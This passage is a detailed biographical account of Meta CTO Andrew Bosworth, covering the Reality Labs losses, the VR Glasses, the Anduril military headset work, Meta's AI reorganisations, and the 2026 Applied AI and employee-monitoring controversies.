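Zuckerberg presented his next attempt, Meta VR Glasses, on 23 September 2026, as Herrera (2026) reported in *Meta announces new lightweight virtual reality glasses to one-up Apple's Vision Pro*. They block out the real world, as a Quest does, but weigh about 100 grams, as much as a deck of cards. Horaczek (2026), in *Meta's new $1,300 VR Glasses*, explains that they are so light because Meta moved the processor, battery and storage into a puck that clips to a pocket and connects to the glasses by cable. The glasses are due in spring 2027 at $1,299.99. Meta (2026) is marketing them for watching films and courtside sport and for working, and says people can wear them comfortably for hours.

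The VR Glasses differ greatly from the headset Bosworth described to Ball in 2024, which had to be "standalone, no wires" and which he hoped would be 100 or 200 grams lighter in about seven years. In three years, Meta has cut about 400 grams from the weight of the Quest 3 by bringing back the wire. The price is also back above $1,000, where the Quest Pro failed. Bosworth had told Ball that weight, cost and performance would continue to conflict and that a designer could have "one and a half of these three", and Meta prioritized low weight over low cost in the VR Glasses.

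### What it has cost

Meta has published separate results for Reality Labs for every year since 2019. The division's operating loss is its running costs minus its revenue.

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Total loss since start of 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $0.50 billion | $4.50 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 2020 | $1.14 billion | $6.62 billion | $11.1 billion |
| 2021 | $2.27 billion | $10.19 billion | $21.3 billion |
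| 2022 | $2.16 billion | $13.72 billion | $35.0 billion |
| 2023 | $1.90 billion | $16.12 billion | $51.2 billion |
| 2024 | $2.15 billion | $17.73 billion | $68.9 billion |
| 2025 | $2.21 billion | $19.19 billion | $88.1 billion |
| January–June 2026 | $0.83 billion | $8.65 billion | $96.7 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $0.44 billion | $4.13 billion | $100.9 billion |

The 2024 and 2025 figures come from Meta's annual results (2026), those for the first half of 2026 from its half-year results (2026), and the latest quarter's figures from Output Lag's report on the October earnings call.

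Press reports give smaller totals for the losses because they start counting later. The often-quoted $64 billion covers 2020 to 2024, and $83 billion covers 2020 to 2025. Other reports count from the last quarter of 2020, including *Meta’s Reality Labs posts $4.4 billion loss in third quarter*, which put the total above $70 billion in the autumn of 2025. TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026) describes losses heading "toward $88 billion", which fits the same starting point. Counted from 2019, the losses passed $100 billion in the summer of 2026, excluding the price of Oculus and everything Facebook spent on it before 2019.

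Meta expects Reality Labs to lose $18–19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027, and Zuckerberg says it should move towards profit after that. If these forecasts are right, Reality Labs had its largest annual loss in 2025.

### Was it worth the money?

Bosworth admitted to Ball that he deliberately says "invest" where an interviewer says "cost". He argues that a new kind of computer can't be ordered from existing suppliers. Someone has to invent the components, build the factories and pay for the ten approaches that fail before the eleventh works. That takes a decade or more, and a company that waits until the market exists will find somebody else in control of it, as Facebook did with phones. He has also pointed out that not all the money goes into virtual worlds. In late 2022 he said that Reality Labs accounted for about a fifth of Meta's spending and that roughly half of the division's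 operating costs went to augmented reality.

Investors were the loudest critics. In October 2022 Brad Gerstner of Altimeter Capital, a Meta shareholder, published an open letter calling the prospect of spending $100 billion on an unknown future "super-sized and terrifying". He asked Meta to cap its spending on the project at $5 billion a year, but Meta kept increasing it. Carmack's objection was in some ways more damaging because he wanted the project to succeed. When he left in December 2022, he told colleagues that Meta had more than enough people and money and wasted much of both.

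In a November 2024 internal memo that Business Insider later published, Bosworth wrote that 2025 would probably decide whether the Reality Labs effort was the work of visionaries or "a legendary misadventure". He said Meta needed better sales and usage, above all for mixed-reality headsets. He also said the phone version of Horizon Worlds, Meta's social network of virtual spaces, had to become a hit for the long-term plan to have a chance.

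The headsets failed that test. Horizon Worlds was already struggling in 2022, when The Wall Street Journal reported that it had fewer than 200,000 monthly users, against an original goal of 500,000 by the end of that year. The phone version never did well enough to persuade Meta to keep up its spending on the metaverse. The glasses did much better than the memo required, but they have hardly changed Reality Labs' finances. The division's revenue was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2021, while its loss nearly doubled. One likely reason is that EssilorLuxottica sells many of the glasses and keeps part of the money. Even if Meta received $300 a pair and the glasses cost nothing to make, it would have to sell another 64 million pairs a year to cover the 2025 loss.

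The glasses do not justify all of the earlier spending either. The bestselling models combine a camera, speakers and a link to an AI model, and they owe little to VR. The wristband and the display do come from the long research programme, but Meta says least about their sales. Bosworth's argument for patience may still prove right about augmented reality, where Meta has working technology that few rivals can match. It is hard to defend for the virtual offices he described in 2017, because Meta had the whole pandemic to sell them. Meta can afford to be wrong, because its apps made an operating profit of $102 billion in 2025 and Reality Labs used up about a fifth of it.

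### The cuts of January 2026 and Horizon Worlds

In January 2026, before the company-wide layoffs of May, Meta cut about 1,500 jobs at Reality Labs, a tenth of the division. It closed three of its own VR game studios, Armature, Sanzaru and Twisted Pixel, and announced the end of Workrooms, the virtual office that had been central to Bosworth's original plan. Meta said it was moving money from the metaverse to wearable devices. Bosworth said VR was still growing, but more slowly than Meta had hoped, so investment had to match that slower growth. He told staff that Horizon would concentrate almost entirely on phones, where it had more potential users and was growing fastest.

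In March Meta went further and told users that they would lose access to Horizon Worlds in VR on 15 June. The remaining regular headset users protested, and within days Bosworth announced on Instagram that Meta had changed its mind. He said existing worlds would stay open in VR for the fans who had written in, but new work would still go to the phone version. The concession required little of Meta and didn't change its strategy, but it spared the company the embarrassment of ending headset access to the virtual world for which it had renamed itself less than five years before.

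### Soldiers' headsets and Detachment 201

Reality Labs found another possible customer in the military. In May 2025 Meta and the weapons company Anduril announced that they would develop headsets and glasses for American soldiers, which would overlay maps, drone video and friendly and enemy positions on what the wearer sees. Meta supplies display and AI technology, and Anduril connects it to Lattice, its software for combining data from sensors on the battlefield. The companies said they were paying for the work themselves. They also wanted to work on an Army programme that Microsoft had struggled with for years, and in September 2025 the Army gave Anduril a $159 million contract for prototypes.

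Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, had also founded Oculus. Facebook pushed him out in 2017, a few months before Bosworth took over. At a Bloomberg conference in June 2025, Bosworth said that opinion in Silicon Valley had turned in favour of military work and that the industry was more patriotic than people thought.

That same month the Army Reserve commissioned him as a lieutenant colonel, along with Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI. The four formed Detachment 201, a unit of part-time technology advisers who serve about 120 hours a year. Officers normally need well over a decade to reach that rank. The Army has long given direct commissions to doctors and lawyers, but critics objected that these men worked for, or had ties to, companies that sold technology to the government or wanted to. An adviser can help such a company without working on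 any contract, by influencing what the Army thinks it needs.

The Army answered that the four would take no part in buying decisions, would not work on projects involving their employers and could not pass on information that gave them an advantage. Bosworth said he was serving in a personal capacity. These rules deal with the most obvious abuses but are harder to apply in his case than in most, because the Army took him on for his knowledge of technology such as headsets and AI. He was also sworn in about two weeks after Meta announced it would build headsets for soldiers.

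## Chief technology officer, and how AI became part of the job, 2022 to 2026

On 22 September 2021, Facebook announced that Bosworth would replace Mike Schroepfer as CTO the following year, in addition to running Reality Labs. Schroepfer had spent 13 years at the company and oversaw AI, virtual reality and blockchain (Wagner, 2021, *Facebook chief technology officer Schroepfer to step down*). He was also known for emotional interviews about harmful posts and the struggle to build AI that could remove them. Vanian thought Bosworth's style contrasted sharply with Schroepfer's and called Bosworth "a loyal soldier". In his announcement, Zuckerberg described the work Bosworth was taking on as "foundational" to building the metaverse.

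Bosworth took over as Meta's chief technology officer on 14 March 2022, though some accounts date the handover to January. Meta's letter to him, which Law Insider reproduces, makes the change effective on that day, and a share-ownership form for the same date, listed as FinancialReports' *Meta Platforms, Inc. Director's Dealing 2022* (2022), names him as CTO. Meta's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2022) gives only the year. It also lists his title of vice president of Reality Labs as ending in 2022, but he continued to run the division.

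### Who ran AI at Meta

Bosworth handed most of Schroepfer's AI organisation to other groups within three months. Jerome Pesenti, who had led it for more than four years, had concluded that a central group made it hard to build AI deeply into Meta's products. On 2 June 2022, Bosworth announced the reorganisation Pesenti had proposed, along with Pesenti's departure, in a post published by Meta (2022). The teams working on recommendations, advertising and protecting users moved to product engineering. Responsible AI, the group concerned with AI's social effects, joined the Social Impact team. The research laboratory FAIR and a team applying AI to augmented reality moved to Reality Labs.

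The timing was unlucky because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Competing with it required devoting many chips and researchers to a few large models, which is difficult when every product group has its own AI team. In February 2023 Zuckerberg began reuniting the scattered teams.

| From | Who ran AI | Bosworth's share |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Jerome Pesenti, head of the central AI organisation | Oversight as CTO, for under three months |
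| June 2022 | The product groups; Joelle Pineau, Antoine Bordes and Yann LeCun at FAIR | FAIR and the augmented-reality AI team, both inside Reality Labs |
| February 2023 | Ahmad Al-Dahle, head of a new generative AI group under Chris Cox, the chief product officer | FAIR stayed in Reality Labs |
| January 2024 | Al-Dahle's group and FAIR, both under Cox | AI for headsets and glasses |
| June 2025 | Alexandr Wang, head of Meta Superintelligence Labs, which took in FAIR | AI for headsets and glasses |
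| March 2026 | Wang for the main models; Maher Saba for Applied AI | Applied AI, which reports to him, and AI for Work |
| September 2026 | As before, with CJ Desai in charge of AI for businesses | No reported change |

Zuckerberg announced the 2023 and 2024 changes publicly, and Meta (2026) announced Desai's appointment as head of its new Enterprise Platform. The reporting lines to Cox and the details of the March 2026 changes come from press reports, some based on internal memos.

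The first Llama, the language model that made Meta a serious competitor, came out of FAIR in February 2023, when FAIR was part of Reality Labs. Bosworth deserves little credit for the research, because he had promised in his announcement to leave FAIR's mission and leaders alone. Al-Dahle's group built the later versions. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) describes an internal debate in the summer of 2023 over whether to release the next version, and presents Zuckerberg as the person who pushed Llama into all of Meta's products.

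Bosworth was more involved in deciding how to use the models. In April 2023 he told Nikkei Asia that he, Zuckerberg and Cox were spending most of their time on AI, and that December he described how generative AI had changed Meta's product plans. Meta's *Celebrating 10 Years of AI Innovation + the Future of AR/VR* explains the reasoning for wearable devices. A language model might combine what a wearer sees, hears and looks at with signals from a wristband, work out what the wearer is trying to do, and help without detailed instructions. Glasses would then be useful before anyone could make a cheap holographic display.

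### Llama 4 and the arrival of Wang

Llama 4 disappointed developers when Meta released it in April 2025. On a podcast in July 2026, Bosworth said Meta had pulled forward bets meant for future models to make Llama 3 stronger, and then fell behind with Llama 4, according to *Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* (2026), a summary on CEOInterviews.AI. This is plausible, since a laboratory that uses its best ideas early has fewer left for the next model, but it doesn't explain why Meta, with its money and staff, could not find new ones in the following year.

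Zuckerberg responded by bringing in an outsider. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its 28-year-old chief executive, Wang. According to Bloomberg's *Meta Taps Scale's 'AI Whisperer' Wang to Speed AI Turnaround* (2025), Wang reported to Zuckerberg, so he did not report to Bosworth. Two weeks later Zuckerberg put Meta's AI teams under Wang in a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*, Goldman (2025) described the change as a bet on capital, talent and computing power.

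Wang was soon at odds with Bosworth and Cox, The New York Times reported. The two older executives wanted the new lab to train its model on Instagram and Facebook data to improve the feeds and advertising. Wang wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Google before thinking about products. Bosworth had seen machine learning pay for itself in advertising, and his position was reasonable, because Meta could earn money from a somewhat weaker model if it predicted users' tastes well. But a model tuned to Meta's feeds could still have been poor at programming or as an assistant, and Meta had just hired Wang to fix that weakness.

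Bosworth supported the lab in public. At Davos in January 2026, he said the lab, then barely six months old, had delivered its first important models for internal use that month. He said they were very good, but that much work remained before Meta could offer them to the public. Outsiders could not test the models then, but his praise held up reasonably well. By June Meta had produced Muse Spark, which Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) called the company's most credible model yet.

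### The changes of March 2026

Bosworth got a large AI organisation of his own, Applied AI, in March 2026. The Decoder's *Meta creates new applied AI engineering division* reported that Maher Saba, a vice president in Reality Labs, would lead the new unit and report to Bosworth, citing a memo that The Wall Street Journal obtained. It was set up to build a "data engine" to help the Superintelligence Labs improve their models faster, and it grew to about 6,500 engineers and product managers.

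Later that month Bosworth also took over the staff programme AI for Work from Guy Rosen, the chief information security officer. In a post on X quoted by PYMNTS's *Meta CTO Leads Efforts to Equip Workforce With AI Tools*, Bosworth wrote that working with AI tools reminded him of learning to code as a teenager. "It feels like a secret superpower," he said, and he wanted people in every role to feel the same. AI use also counted in performance reviews, according to Semafor's *Meta ramps up AI adoption push* (2026), so high usage at Meta is poor evidence that staff find the tools helpful.

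The third name is the Agent Transformation Accelerator. In Bosworth's official biography, Meta calls it "newly formed" and says it aims to change how the company works through AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer, and to speed up improvements to the core models. These aims are nearly the same as those of AI for Work and Applied AI. Meta mentions neither in the biography, so the Accelerator probably now covers the work of both, and it may be AI for Work with a new name and a wider remit. Meta has not published an organisation chart that would confirm this.

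The two kinds of work support each other. When an employee gives an agent a job and corrects its mistakes, the corrections can be used to train a better agent, which the employee can then trust with a bigger job. That is a good reason to put both under one executive. It also made that executive responsible for persuading employees to adopt the tools and for collecting data from those employees.

### What the drafted engineers did

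Saba split Applied AI into one team that builds interfaces and tools and another that carries out tasks, generates data and writes evaluations. The results "flow back" to the teams that train the models, according to eWeek's *Meta Builds New AI 'Data Engine' Teams to Train Smarter Models*.

A common method in the industry shows why a company might want engineers for this. Suppose an engineer takes a program with a bug and writes a test that only a correct repair will pass. The model tries the repair 100 times and passes the test 20 times. Training then makes the kind of steps it took in those 20 attempts more likely. Afterwards, other engineers try the model on bugs it has never seen, to find out whether it has learned to repair programs in general or only this one.

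A task that the model always passes or always fails is almost useless for training, because the model learns from the difference between good and bad attempts. As the model improves, it starts to pass the easy tasks every time, and somebody has to write harder ones. The best argument for Meta's decision to draft its own staff is that contractors can label photographs, but it takes a good engineer to write a problem just beyond a good coding model and to judge the answer.

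The work could still be miserable. Many of the engineers had joined Meta to build products, but now they wrote exercises, checked answers and labelled data for a model that another division would train. Some described this as menial, and The Next Web's *'It's literally the gulag'* took its title from their name for the unit.

There were too few managers to help much. Applied AI allowed up to 50 employees per manager, a ratio that management experts questioned in *Meta's new AI team has 50 engineers per boss* (Zillman, 2026). At that ratio, 6,500 people need only 130 managers, and a manager who spent a whole 40-hour week in one-on-one meetings would have 48 minutes for each person. Such a structure can suit experienced people who have chosen their work, but many people in Applied AI had just been moved into unfamiliar work against their wishes. In 2008, Bosworth's Bootcamp had given new engineers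 mentors and let them choose their team.

### Recording clicks and keystrokes

In April 2026 Meta began installing software on its American employees' computers to record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, along with occasional pictures of their screens. The company called it the Model Capability Initiative. An agent that operates a computer has to decide from the screen what to click or type next, and public text contains few examples of people doing this. A picture of an employee's screen paired with the employee's next click is such an example.

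Bosworth told staff he was working towards a company where agents "primarily do the work" while people direct and review them. Platformer published his curt answers to their questions in *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Employees worried about private matters in Gmail being recorded, and he suggested that they not check personal email on a work computer. When somebody asked what kind of privacy review the project had undergone, he replied, "the usual kind?" He answered a question about opting out with "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop."

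Meta said it would not use the recordings in performance reviews and had safeguards for sensitive content. It did not introduce the system in Europe because of privacy and labour law. More than 1,600 employees, about 2% of the workforce, signed a petition against the recording. That is a large number given that they had to sign by name while the company was preparing layoffs.

The timing made the project look worse. In the same week, Meta confirmed that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its staff, and leave 6,000 vacancies unfilled. In May it carried out the cuts and reassigned about 7,000 other people. The cuts and reassignments together affected nearly one employee in five. The 7,000 probably include many of the people in Applied AI.

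Meta said the cuts were meant to make it more efficient, while it spent up to $135 billion in 2026, largely on AI infrastructure. Even if each of the 8,000 jobs had cost $500,000 a year, cutting them would have saved $4 billion, or 3% of that spending. Zuckerberg had said that one talented person could now finish projects that used to need a big team, and employees could reasonably conclude that Meta was recording their work in order to need fewer of them. Bosworth's description of people directing agents did not contradict that conclusion, because he did not say how many people would be needed.

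### "Atrocious"

By June, employees were openly angry. One interrupted a company-wide livestream and told the hosts to pass on an insult to a senior executive, according to a recording that WIRED heard and The Next Web described. Bosworth then wrote in a memo that the company had done an "atrocious job" of introducing the AI reorganisation. WIRED obtained the memo, and Tech Brew's *Meta's move-fast-and-break-morale era* summarises WIRED's report.

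In his apology, Bosworth conceded that Meta had explained the change badly, but he defended the change itself, including the decision to draft engineers. Better communication would have helped people who did not know why they had been moved, but it could have done little for those who understood the reason and disliked the work.

He promised changes to the unit, and Meta planned hackathons, more social events and better-stocked office kitchens. Tech Brew dismissed the remedies as parties and snacks. There is no good public evidence that Meta carried out all of these plans or that morale recovered. Stocking the kitchens would be the easiest step, but it was the least likely to help. A real remedy would have been to let engineers return to product work after a fixed period, or to give them managers with time to listen.

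In July an employee asked whether the time saved by AI could become time off. Bosworth called the question "very dumb" and said that people should use the gains to build more, and to build "cooler stuff" (Stan, 2026, *Meta's CTO told employees to stop asking for more time off*; TechRadar, *Meta chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth says AI productivity gains should now*). He later apologised for his tone but not for his answer.

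The answer has some logic, because if every company's engineers become twice as fast, a company that gives them the saved time as holiday will fall behind one that uses it to build more products. But the question was not dumb. Meta had just taken part of the gain it hoped for by cutting its workforce, and the remaining employees were supplying both the labour and the training data, so it was reasonable to ask what share they would get. Bosworth had presented AI as a personal superpower in March, but by July the benefits he had in mind were mostly for the company.

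### Bosworth's authority over Meta's models

Applied AI gave Bosworth influence over how Meta trains its models, because the people who choose the tasks and write the evaluations help determine what a model becomes good at, even if someone else runs the training. Some reports in March said that engineering teams, data pipelines and oversight of two forthcoming models, code-named Avocado and Mango, had moved out of Wang's control. Sources at Meta told NDTV that the new organisation did not reduce Wang's role. They had an interest in saying so, but the description of Applied AI as a supplier to the Superintelligence Labs supports them. Three months later, Ars Technica still treated Wang as responsible for Meta's AI revival.

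There is no good evidence that Bosworth decides which models Meta releases. Zuckerberg made himself the public face of the Llama releases, and Wang reports directly to him. Bosworth's one documented decision on safety, in 2022, moved Responsible AI out of his own organisation and into Social Impact. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, the safety policy it published in February 2025, left judgements about dangerous models to senior decision-makers. Bosworth may well be one of them, but the policy gave the CTO no particular role. He has been in Zuckerberg's inner circle for two decades and probably has more say than his formal duties suggest, but that is a guess about private conversations.

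Bosworth often speaks for Meta in interviews about work that Wang runs, which can make his authority over the models seem larger than it is. In July 2026 he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Meta's Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*, that the era of the big monolithic model was over and that having a state-of-the-art one "doesn't mean you win". He argued that companies can rent a model, so there is more value in the products built around it. He had taken much the same position against Wang the year before. It is also a convenient position for him, because he runs devices and internal tools at a company whose models had been behind.

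He was still CTO in December 2026. EconoTimes' *Meta CTO Says Apple's AI Challenges Could Invite Cooperation* reported that he thought Apple trailed its competitors in data, computing power, talent and models. He thought this could make Apple more willing to work with outside partners, even while it remained Meta's rival.
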